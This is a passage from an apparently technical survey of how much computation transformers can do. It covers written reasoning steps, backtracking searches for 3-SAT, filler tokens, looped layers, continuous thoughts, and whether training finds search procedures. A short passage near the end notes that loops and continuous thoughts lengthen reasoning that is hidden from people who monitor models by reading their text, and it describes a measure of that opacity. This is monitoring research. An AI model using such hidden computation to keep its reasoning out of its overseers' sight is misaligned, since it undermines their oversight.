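1. It adds up all the moves to find the machine's current square.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was on that square, and reads the symbol written then. If there was no such step, it reads the original symbol from the prompt, or a blank.
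3. It looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and writes the next change.

Suppose the machine starts on square 1, writes a 1 and moves right, writes a 0 and moves right, then writes a 1 and moves left. The moves add up to one square right, so the machine is on square 2. It last wrote on that square in its second step, so it now reads a 0.

Attention complicates the first step because it averages numbers instead of adding them. A net move of one square to the right appears as 1/3 after three moves but as 1/5 after five. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore store a second number, one divided by the number of moves, next to each average. The pairs (1/3, 1/3) and (1/5, 1/5) point in the same direction, so rescaling them to the same length makes them identical. The network can then recognise a square that the machine visited before.

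The proof assumes an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions. It also assumes a slightly more general way of rescaling vectors than most models use. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a newer proof, from 2026, that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine.

### What each number of steps makes possible

Merrill and Sabharwal used this simulation to work out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of written steps.

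| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a fixed transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a set of texts that a program can recognise by reading each one from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. Following the cups is a task of this kind, because the program only has to remember which of 120 arrangements the cups are in.

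A model gains very little from log n steps. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 ones and zeros can form only about a million texts. A circuit can include a copy of the network for each text, check all of them in parallel to find the one the model would write, and output the answer that follows it. This makes the circuit larger but not deeper. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that such a model is still limited to TC0, a tighter bound than the one in the table. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier found no concrete reasoning problem that log n steps would help solve.

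The last row combines two results. First, a polynomial-time Turing machine takes polynomially many steps, so the transformer can simulate it with polynomially many tokens. Second, an ordinary program can simulate the transformer in polynomial time if the number of written tokens, t, is polynomial in the number of input tokens, n. Each pass compares the newest position with all earlier ones, which adds up to at most about (n + t)² comparisons of short numbers.

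Polynomially long texts are therefore enough for the easy problems that a single pass probably can't solve. One example is deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point to another, for which Merrill and Sabharwal give a bound of about n² steps. Another is 2-SAT, which reduces to following such links.

A fixed transformer can therefore solve 3-SAT with polynomially many tokens if and only if P = NP. If a transformer could do this, running it would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Conversely, if P = NP, a transformer could simulate the polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. Any other fixed model that takes polynomial time per token would also need P = NP. If the parameters may differ for each input length, as in Li and colleagues' version, transformers with polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P/poly. They could then solve 3-SAT if and only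 if P/poly contains NP, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

*Rethinking the Unsolvable* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. It proves that models prompted to imitate a search algorithm can solve all of NP with polynomially long reasoning, but it counts only the tokens along one successful path. A satisfying assignment for 100 variables takes only 100 values to write, but a model may have to try other assignments before finding it, and those failed attempts use tokens too.

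### A transformer that solves 3-SAT by backtracking

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, designed a transformer that carries out such a search. For formulas with up to p variables, it has seven layers and a number of parameters proportional to p². It writes values for the variables, a marker before each value that it merely assumes, and another marker when it backtracks. At each position it follows the first of these rules that applies:

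1. If the current values satisfy every clause, write "satisfiable".
2. If a clause fails and no assumption remains to undo, write "unsatisfiable".
3. If a clause fails, write the backtracking marker.
4. After a backtracking marker, copy the previous attempt up to its last assumption, then write the opposite value for that variable, without an assumption marker.
5. If a clause forces a value, write that value.
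6. Otherwise, write an assumption marker and then a value for a variable that has none yet.

For the seven clauses on A, B and C, suppose the transformer always assumes "false" first, and writes C as true when the clauses force it both ways. It then makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Values written | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assume A false, assume B false, C true | "A or B or not C" fails |
| 2 | Assume A false, B true, C true | "A or not B or not C" fails |
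| 3 | A true, assume B false, C true | "not A or B or not C" fails |
| 4 | A true, B true, C true | Every clause holds |

The text has 20 tokens: twelve values, four assumption markers, three backtracking markers and the answer. If the transformer assumed "true" first, it would need only six tokens, because its first guesses for A and B would be right and the clause "not A or not B or C" would then force C to be true. If the formula also contains the eighth clause, the transformer has to rule out both values of A, so it writes 20 tokens whichever value it tries first.

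Each pass checks all the clauses at once. To do this, the network represents a clause by six numbers, one each for A, B, C, not A, not B and not C. "A or B or not C" becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. A second list has a 1 for each of the six that the current values don't make false. If A and B are false and C has no value yet, this list is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the number of parts of the clause that could still be true. Here the total is one, because only "not C" could still be true, so C must be false. A total of zero would mean the clause has failed.

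Attention computes this number for every clause in parallel and picks out the clauses with the smallest number. Adding clauses to a formula therefore doesn't require a longer text, as long as the search tries the same values.

### How many tokens the search takes

Pan and colleagues proved that their transformer never writes more than p × 2^(p+1) tokens for a problem with p variables, which is about 42 million tokens for 20 variables. Writing out all 2^p assignments in full, with a marker before every value, would take roughly the same number.

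They also built the network and ran it on 102,000 random formulas with 4 to 20 variables, all near the hardest ratio of clauses to variables. A third of the formulas came from pairs that differed in a single place, one satisfiable and the other not, so that the network couldn't infer the answer from overall statistics. The network answered every question correctly and never wrote more than about 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, where p is the number of variables. For 20 variables, that limit is about 500 tokens, compared with more than a million possible assignments. The one-token design from earlier needed about 21 billion parameters for formulas of this size.

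| Variables | Proven upper bound (tokens) | 8p × 2^(0.08p) (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,480 | about 140 |
| 20 | about 42 million | about 490 |
| 50 | 10^17 | 6,400 (illustrative) |
| 100 | 3 × 10^32 | about 205,000 (illustrative) |
| 200 | 6 × 10^62 | about 105 million (illustrative) |

The last three rows extrapolate beyond the tested sizes, assuming the same formula still holds. If it does, a million tokens would be enough for about 125 variables. By the earlier count, an exhaustive search over 100 variables would take 10^19 tokens.

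This extrapolation is unreliable for two reasons. Between 4 and 20 variables, the factor 2^(0.08p) grows only from 1.2 to 3, so the tests give little evidence of how fast the exponential part grows. The tests also used random formulas, and formulas designed to be hard could take far more tokens. The factor is multiplied by only about 1.057 for each added variable, compared with 1.307 in the best practical guarantee for all formulas.

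The network's precision also matters. Softmax attention always gives some weight to the wrong clauses, and Pan and colleagues had to scale up the attention scores to make this error small enough. With too little scaling, accuracy fell as the number of variables grew. A network with fixed parameters would therefore make mistakes on large enough formulas, however much text it could write.

### Models that learned the same search

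Pan and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, to write searches in this format. They trained each model on 500,000 formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables, and on searches written by a conventional solver.

On new formulas in the same size range, the models gave the right final answer at least 99% of the time, even when the formulas came from a different random distribution. Every token of the search was correct in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the distributions used for training and testing. There are too many formulas to memorise, so the models must have learned a procedure.

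The trained models didn't learn a method that works for larger formulas. Those trained on up to 10 variables became much less accurate beyond 10, and those trained on up to 15 did so beyond 15. Unfamiliar variable numbers can't explain this, because Pan and colleagues had shuffled the numbering so that the models saw every number up to 20 in training. They relate the failure to their theory, in which the size of the network depends on the number of variables. But one hand-built seven-layer network handled formulas with any number of variables from 4 to 20, so the training method may be a larger obstacle than network size.

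### Memory as a second limit

Backtracking takes a lot of time but little memory. The search only needs the formula and the current values, at most one for each variable. A model that writes its search as ordinary text also keeps every failed attempt, and every later pass reads all of them. The text can exceed the model's context window well before the search ends.

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets a model erase reasoning that it no longer needs. The model writes one marker before a subtask, a second before the result and a third after the result. A simple program then deletes the markers and the work, keeping only the result. For the seven clauses, the model could replace everything it wrote about A being false with a note that A can't be false. Subtasks can contain further subtasks, so the model can erase finished work at every level of a search.

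They tested this on 3-SAT, on the game-like formulas with "for every value" and "for some value", and on Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about five houses determine the colour, owner, pet and other details of each.

| Puzzle | Longest text without erasing | Longest text with erasing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens |
| "For every" and "for some" formulas, 10 variables | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens |
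| Einstein's puzzle, five houses | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens |

Without erasing, Yang and colleagues' models write texts for 3-SAT that are about a hundred times as long as those of Pan and colleagues' transformer for the same number of variables. This is mainly because Yang and colleagues' models also write out the simplified formulas during the search, while Pan and colleagues' transformer writes only values and markers and rereads the original clauses. So the number of tokens depends heavily on how much work each pass does, even if the basic search is the same.

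The main tests all used small transformers that could process 2,048 tokens at once. On 3-SAT with 10 variables, the model without erasing got 50% right, no better than chance, and the model with erasing got 100%. On the formulas with "for every" and "for some", the scores at nine variables were 69% and 100%. On Einstein's puzzle with five houses, they were 25% and 97%, using a model with 25 million parameters. With three houses, both models got 99%. Each score comes from 100 test problems. The models without erasing didn't have room for their complete reasoning on the larger problems, so we'd expect them to do poorly on those.

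Erasing doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model has to write, but each one takes less computation. If a model writes 150,000 tokens and keeps them all, it attends to about 75,000 earlier tokens, on average, for each new one. When erasing keeps the text to at most 649 tokens, attention takes less than a hundredth as much computation. Even so, the model took about 43 seconds to solve Einstein's puzzle.

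Yang and colleagues also proved that this method works for any computation. If a Turing machine takes T steps and uses S squares of tape, a transformer with erasing can simulate it by writing a number of tokens proportional to T, while the length of its text stays at most proportional to S. Summarising the tape after every step would take too many tokens, so the transformer summarises it only when the text is at least twice as long as the summary that would replace it. This keeps the total number of tokens proportional to T.

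A model that can erase tokens can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, while keeping its text to polynomial length. PSPACE contains all of NP, as well as the formulas with "for every" and "for some". Without erasing, it can solve only the problems in P with a text of that length. But the known methods for the hardest problems in PSPACE take exponential time, so the model may have to write and erase exponentially many tokens even though its text stays short.

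### How few tokens could be enough

Some problems require exponentially many tokens, and the proof relies on no unproved assumptions. An ordinary program can simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t tokens in roughly (n + t)² steps. If a problem takes T steps on every ordinary computer, and T is much larger than n², a transformer therefore needs at least about √T tokens to solve it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that determining who wins from a given chess position, on boards of any size, takes exponential time if games can last as long as the players like. A fixed transformer that does this for every board size therefore needs exponentially many tokens. The proof uses the time-hierarchy theorem, which Sikka and Sikka cite. Xia and colleagues show that exponentially many tokens are also enough for every problem that a program can solve in exponential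 time.

No such proof exists for 3-SAT. If P ≠ NP, the number of tokens must grow faster than any polynomial, but this doesn't determine how much faster. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 3-SAT requires exponentially long reasoning, basing this on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted that hypothesis, and a transformer that simulated one of the new algorithms would need only subexponentially many tokens. The transformer's numbers would need enough bits to distinguish all the positions in such a long text.

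Neither Yang and colleagues' practical results nor the link between polynomially many tokens and P = NP depends on the hypothesis. The older conjecture by Stearns and Hunt would still give a strong lower bound. If every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^0.99) steps in the worst case, the number of tokens must eventually exceed 2^(n^0.98).

Researchers have also studied lower bounds for much easier tasks. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer can't follow the cups using a number of tokens proportional to log n. Li and colleagues' results imply, without any unproved assumption, that a network with a fixed number of bits per number can't even determine whether a count is odd or even with this many tokens. Malach's linear predictors can do it because they compare exact sums. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention a 2025 proof by Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues of lower bounds for several standard algorithmic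 tasks on transformers with a simplified form of attention.

Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random 3-SAT formulas with six or more clauses per variable almost always have no solution, and that every proof of this by combining clauses is exponentially long. A completed backtracking search can be turned into such a proof of about the same length. Pan and colleagues' transformer would therefore need exponentially many tokens on these formulas as the number of variables grows, however well it chose which variable to try next. Erasing old attempts would shorten the text at any one time but wouldn't reduce the total number of tokens generated.

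A model that used another method might avoid this limit, just as a transformer that simulated elimination would avoid it on Urquhart's odd-and-even formulas.

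## Extra computation without written steps

By Premise 3, a model does a bounded amount of work per token. The written steps in the previous section get around this bound by adding tokens. A model can also compute for longer before its answer without writing any reasoning. There are three main ways to do this, some of which add width and others depth.

| Method | What the model does | What it adds |
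|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens, also called pause tokens | Reads tokens without content between the question and the answer | Width |
| Looped layers | Runs the same layers several times before it gives its output | Depth |
| Continuous thoughts | Feeds its last vector back in place of a written token | Depth |

### Filler tokens

A row of dots gives each layer more positions, and the network can use the vector at each position to work on a different part of the problem. Unlike written steps, the dots are the same for every question, so they carry no results from one pass to the next and the network can process them all at once. A 60-layer network therefore still has only 60 layers in sequence.

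Filler tokens can't take a transformer beyond TC0, because they make the equivalent counting circuit wider but not deeper. If a question of 1,000 tokens comes with a million filler tokens, each attention step compares up to 10^12 pairs of positions. The number of gates this takes is large but still polynomial in the length of the question, as Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*.

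Extra width can still help with problems inside TC0. Pfau and colleagues tested this on a version of 3SUM, which asks whether any three rows in a list of short rows of digits add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three rows do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With enough dots, a network can assign one dot to each pair of rows and add the pair there. In the next layer, each dot's position checks whether a third row completes the sum, and the answer position then checks whether any dot has a match.

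Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on this task. For lists of 12 rows, it got 100% right with filler tokens and 66% without them. The 66% was close to guessing, even though the version without filler made five times as many passes through the training data. On an easier task about pairs of rows, accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

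The models learned to use the dots only when half of their training examples showed the sums of all pairs written out, so that each sum could be computed independently of the others. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler examples alone, accuracy on lists of 14 rows stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. When the written examples had steps that depended on earlier steps, eight of nine training runs did not benefit from filler.

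Later proofs determined exactly how much filler can add. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0 whose circuits a simple rule can generate. Their construction uses one blank token for each way of choosing k positions in the text, which for 3SUM means one for every triple of rows. The transformer checks each choice at its own blank token, then combines the results through attention. Questions about positions in the text that use "there is", "for every" and "for most" describe exactly the problems in TC0, and the transformer needs one layer for each of these phrases in a question.

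In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved, without relying on unproved assumptions, that the extra positions let some transformers compute more. Transformers of fixed depth can't compute everything in AC0, which is TC0 without the counting gates, if the length of their vectors grows like log n and they store each number in a fixed number of bits. With polynomially many pause tokens, they can. In experiments, two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a count is odd or even when they had pause tokens, but apparently couldn't without them.

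For 3-SAT, blank tokens could replace most of the parameters in the earlier one-token design, which had a separate checker for each assignment. With one blank token per assignment, the network could use the same small checker at every blank token, taking the values to test from the binary digits of the token's position number. Twenty variables would take about a million blank tokens instead of 21 billion parameters. But the number of blank tokens doubles with each added variable, so 100 variables would take about 10^30.

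### Looped layers

A looped transformer repeats a block of its layers before it gives an output, so its depth can grow with the question while its parameters stay the same. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what such a network can solve if it also has polynomially many blank tokens.

| Loops for an input of n tokens | What the network can solve |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | TC1, which includes 2-SAT, following one-way links and evaluating true-or-false formulas |
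| Proportional to (log n)^d | TC^d, the problems that counting circuits of that depth can solve |
| Any fixed power of log n | NC, the problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel |

The second row uses the doubling trick. To follow one-way links in a graph of 1,000 points, it needs only about ten rounds but about a billion blank tokens for its intermediate results.

Most specialists believe that some problems in P are outside NC, and such problems would need more loops. Xu and Sato (2026) note in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that looped transformers with polynomially many loops can carry out any polynomial-time computation. They can solve 3-SAT with that many loops only if P = NP, and the same is true with polynomially many written steps.

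Looping raises the bound in premise 3, but the work required by an exponential search grows much faster. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran all its layers 1,000 times for one token, it would perform about 98 trillion operations. By the earlier, generous count, that is enough to test every assignment of 46 variables instead of 36.

### Small looped networks on Sudoku and mazes

A 9-by-9 Sudoku with 25 given digits has 56 blank cells and about 3 × 10^53 ways to fill them. Researchers have trained small looped networks to solve such puzzles without writing any steps.

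The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples, updates its internal state up to 16 times per puzzle. It solves 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very difficult Sudokus, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). *Less is More* (2025) introduced the smaller Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), in which a two-layer network alternately updates a draft answer and a separate working state. TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, and a version with 7 million parameters solved 85.3% of Maze-Hard, a set of 30-by-30 mazes.

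HRM also has a hierarchy, in which one part updates quickly and another slowly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a looped transformer of the same size without this hierarchy. At its best, it solved 51.4% of 500 new puzzles, close to HRM's reported score. The repetition may therefore matter more than the hierarchy. After two more rounds of training, the same network solved only 25.4%.

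The loops seem to guess a puzzle's whole answer rather than work it out one deduction at a time. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) draw this conclusion about HRM. They found that a wrong answer suddenly becomes right at one critical step instead of improving steadily. HRM can also settle into different final states for the same puzzle, and it can fail on a puzzle with a single blank cell. Ren and Liu raised its score on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 96.9% by giving it more and better guesses, which they did by varying the training data, the presentation of each puzzle and the trained network itself.

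### A solver that hardly uses its search

Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, studied the Lattice Deduction Transformer, a network built explicitly to search. It keeps a list of possible digits for each cell, and a looped network crosses off those it classifies as impossible. The solver tries one digit when several remain in a cell, and starts again when a cell has none left. An exact checker releases only correct grids, so the solver never gives a wrong answer, though it may give no answer.

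Komissarov added backtracking and a memory of grids that had already failed. Neither was used on 6-by-6 puzzles with 20 given digits, because one pass of the network left exactly one digit in every cell. Each pass already repeats the same layers several times, so this repetition may be useful even if the backtracking isn't.

On harder puzzles with 14 given digits, the solver found 137 of 180 solutions, or 76.1%, with or without backtracking. In all 43 failures, the first pass had crossed off a digit that the solution needed. The solver never restores a crossed-off digit, so searching from that point could not find the solution. Backtracking did save work by reducing the number of wrong grids the solver completed from 74,864 to 50.

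The network's mistakes depended on the digit involved, so Komissarov ran it on eight copies of each puzzle with the digits randomly renamed and kept every digit that survived in at least one copy. This raised accuracy from 76.1% to 100% without retraining. For 9-by-9 puzzles with 25 given digits, random renaming during training raised accuracy from below 1% to 96.5%.

Search did help when Komissarov gave the network uncoloured graphs of 40 points to colour with three colours. On graphs averaging three links per point, backtracking added about 2.9 percentage points. The first pass can't rule out any colour at any point, because swapping two colours throughout a solution gives another solution.

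The network solved none of the graphs with 3.5 or more links per point, while an ordinary backtracking program typically solved each graph in about a millisecond. At four links per point, twelve times as much search raised the network's accuracy only from zero to 1.9%. Training on four times as many sample solutions per graph raised accuracy to about 15%.

### Vectors in place of words

Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a language model reason in continuous thoughts. After a pass, the model uses the final vector as the next input instead of choosing a token, so results from the last layer return to the first, as they do with written steps. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 17 bits, whereas a vector of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000 bits.

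The extra room lets a model follow several paths at once. Suppose one-way links lead from point A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E and F. The model represents each point as its own direction in vector space, and a set of points as the sum of their directions.

| Step | Points in the vector |
|---|---|
| Start | A |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |

In each step, attention finds all links that start at a point already in the vector and adds to the vector the points they lead to. To find out whether F is reachable, the model checks whether the vector has a component in F's direction. A model that writes one point at a time might go from A to B to D, reach a dead end, and have to go back and try C.

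Hanlin Zhu, Shibo Hao and colleagues proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that a two-layer transformer can solve such problems in this way. It needs at most as many continuous thoughts as there are links between the start and the farthest reachable point. If every reachable point in a graph of 1,000 points is within ten links of the start, ten continuous thoughts are enough, compared with up to a million tokens under the earlier bound for written steps. If the points form a single chain, though, the model needs about 1,000 continuous thoughts, because each one extends the paths by only one link.

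### Why superposition doesn't remove the exponential cost

The method works for graphs because a vector needs only n numbers to have a separate direction for each of n points. A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, so giving each one its own direction would take an exponentially long vector.

A vector of 10,000 numbers can fit far more than 10,000 directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. But these directions interfere when the model adds them up. With k random directions in the sum, the noise is about √(k/10,000) times as large as the signal from one of them. With 100 directions, the noise is about 10% as large as the signal, and with 10,000 it is as large as the signal.

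However the information is arranged, a vector needs at least 2^n bits to record which of the 2^n assignments are still possible, if it must be able to represent any set of them. The vector's 160,000 bits are therefore enough for 17 variables but not for 18.

However, a model may not need to represent every possible set. A formula is a short description of its satisfying assignments, and a vector could easily store one with 100 variables and 427 clauses. The hard part is deciding whether the set it describes is empty, which is the original question. A CDCL solver uses short clauses to represent huge sets of assignments, and a continuous thought could in principle do something similar.

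As with loops and written steps, a fixed model with polynomially many continuous thoughts of polynomial size can solve 3-SAT only if P = NP, whatever the vectors represent. The vectors could still let the model follow many paths at once, making a search much shorter.

### Written and latent thought compared

Xu and Sato compare written reasoning with what they call latent thought, which includes looped transformers and continuous thoughts. They represent a computation as a circuit. Written reasoning takes about one token for each gate. Latent thought can evaluate all the gates in a layer at once, so the number of iterations grows only with the circuit's depth. For a circuit of 1,000 gates in ten layers, written reasoning would take roughly 1,000 tokens and latent thought roughly ten iterations.

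The comparison counts steps, not total work. In Xu and Sato's construction, the vector needs about as many numbers as the circuit has gates. A circuit for exhaustive search over 100 variables is shallow, so it would take few iterations, but each vector would need more than 10^30 numbers. A looped transformer also recomputes every position of the text in each iteration, while a model that writes tokens can reuse stored results for earlier positions. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still similar, because computers can do the extra work in parallel.

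They show that polynomial-size networks with (log n)^k iterations of latent thought can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, if the network can differ for each input length. The same number of written steps can't go beyond TC^(k−1), because Li and colleagues showed that a network with log n written steps stays within TC0, so those steps add no more depth than one iteration of latent thought.

Written reasoning has a different advantage because a model can choose its tokens at random, and repeated random choices can estimate how many solutions a problem has. Xu and Sato prove that this lets written reasoning approximate some probability distributions that latent thought without random choices cannot.

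### Large models without visible reasoning

Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly. In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that newer models do benefit. He gave models maths questions followed by either a list of numbers counting up from 1 or repeated copies of the question, and told them to answer immediately.

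On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right with nothing added, 51.0% with the numbers up to 300 added, and 51.2% when the question appeared five times. It got 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, so the extra positions gave about an eighth of the gain that written steps did. On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2% right with nothing added, 31.8% with filler, and 68.3% with ten copies of the question.

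In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on similar arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The table shows the accuracy of six of them without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
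| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

GPT-5.5 hardly needs filler for these problems. Its results are less certain than the others because its interface doesn't let researchers write the start of the answer, which makes selection effects harder to rule out.

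Some of the gains from filler may not come from extra computation on the question. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen3-235B's filler positions from reading anything before them, and the filler still improved the model's multiplication. Those positions couldn't have worked on the problem, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

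More direct evidence of useful computation comes from other models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The researchers could read intermediate values from the vectors at the filler positions. When they replaced the stored results at those positions with results from another question, DeepSeek V3 changed its answer in about 35% of cases and gave the other question's answer in 6%.

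The order of these values fits the theory that filler adds width. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 forms the values one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appear in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on average patterns in a single task, so they don't claim that the model uses different algorithms in the two cases.

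These problems have short chains of steps and no large space of candidates, so the results show that models can use extra positions but not that they can search with them. Training a model to do more with filler is also difficult. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with rewards for correct answers, and it came to use certain kinds of filler more often but gained no lasting advantage from them. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports more success in training fixed blocks of filler tokens as a workspace.

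Loops and continuous thoughts allow longer hidden chains of reasoning than filler does, which matters to people who monitor models by reading what they write. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which builds on earlier work at Google DeepMind, proposes measuring these chains by the longest sequence of dependent computations that doesn't pass through a readable token. Running all of a network's layers 16 times makes this sequence about 16 times as long, while adding filler tokens to the prompt hardly changes it.

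## Whether training finds the search procedure

For most of the networks in the last few sections, someone chose the parameters by hand or proved that suitable ones exist. Training has to find such parameters, usually by starting from random values and making many small adjustments, each meant to lower the loss a little. If a search procedure has five parts, and a network with four of them predicts no better than a network with none, these adjustments may never produce the whole procedure.

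Pan and colleagues' hand-built transformer solved 3-SAT problems at every size they tested, but the ones they trained did not. Their results illustrate this gap between expressivity and learnability. Researchers studying why training misses a procedure have mostly used path-finding tasks, which ordinary programs can solve almost instantly.

### A path with one real choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task, in which several arms of equal length lead away from a starting point. Suppose there are two arms:

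4 → 9 → 2 → 6

4 → 7 → 1 → 5

The prompt lists the six links in random order, followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 5. The model has to write the path 4, 7, 1, 5. It has only one choice to make, between 9 and 7, because only one link leads out of each later point. The easiest way to choose is to work backwards from the goal. Only 1 leads to 5, only 7 leads to 1, and 4 leads to 7.

In training, the model predicts each token of the path from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. To predict 1, it only has to find the link that starts at 7, because 7 is already in the text. The model learns this copying rule quickly. Division was a similar shortcut in the texts with prime products. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's face.

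Once the model can copy, it can learn more only from the first choice, which it gets right only if every lookup in a chain is right. If the chain has five lookups and the network could use any of ten operations for each, there are 100,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a combination with one wrong operation does no better than a random guess, so training can't build on partly correct combinations.

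Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 examples of each graph shape. The models learned their training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is right half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. They also began some answers with a randomly chosen neighbour of the start node, and the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

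The models learned the task when the training texts gave the path backwards. This version needs only one lookup per token, so it doesn't show that a single pass can do the whole chain. In a more informative experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct previous tokens with blanks, so the model had to predict the entire path from the prompt. The models usually failed to learn this, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the whole path, including the first choice.

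On the path-star task, the model never learns to pick the right first token. This failure differs from the familiar worry that errors accumulate. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it usually picks good tokens, so it might recover by checking its work and going back.

### Learning one lookup at a time

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that ordinary autoregressive transformers can learn the task, and attributes earlier failures to excess supervision. During training, the model sees the correct previous tokens, which make the rest of the path so easy to predict that training never requires the model to look up several links in a row.

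The original task remained unlearnable even with nine points and 100 million newly generated examples. Several small changes to the training made it learnable:

| Change | What the model can practise |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the correct previous tokens | Looking up two or more links at once |
| Predict later points of the path as well as the next one | The same, over several distances |
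| Use any point on the arm as the goal | Goals one step away, then two, then three |
| Mix arms of different lengths | Short arms before long ones |
| Let the arms branch | Choices between shorter branches |

If the goal is next to the start, for example, the first choice is the goal. If the goal is two steps away, the model needs one lookup, and it can build up to longer paths from there. The copying shortcut still works on these examples, so removing the shortcut isn't essential.

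Another experiment suggests that following an arm is harder to learn than choosing between arms. Frydenlund trained models to list the first and last point of every arm before giving the path. The models could write a correct first point but usually couldn't find the other end of the same arm, although following an arm involves no choice. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task.

None of the changes worked reliably on larger graphs, and Frydenlund tested graphs with at most five arms and 15 points per arm. Frydenlund also warns against using these tasks as a stand-in for search in general, because some of their difficulties may not occur in other search problems.

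*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured what models learn without training on easier versions of the problem. Each model trained on arms of a single length and had to name the first point on the correct arm without writing any steps. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan up to three steps ahead, and the much larger Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, but it reached seven with examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off.

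Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance. But models that had learned shorter arms beat chance on arms of up to eight steps, so they could carry out a procedure at lengths where direct training couldn't find it. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the path backwards from the goal, it solved 20-step arms after only 20 training updates.

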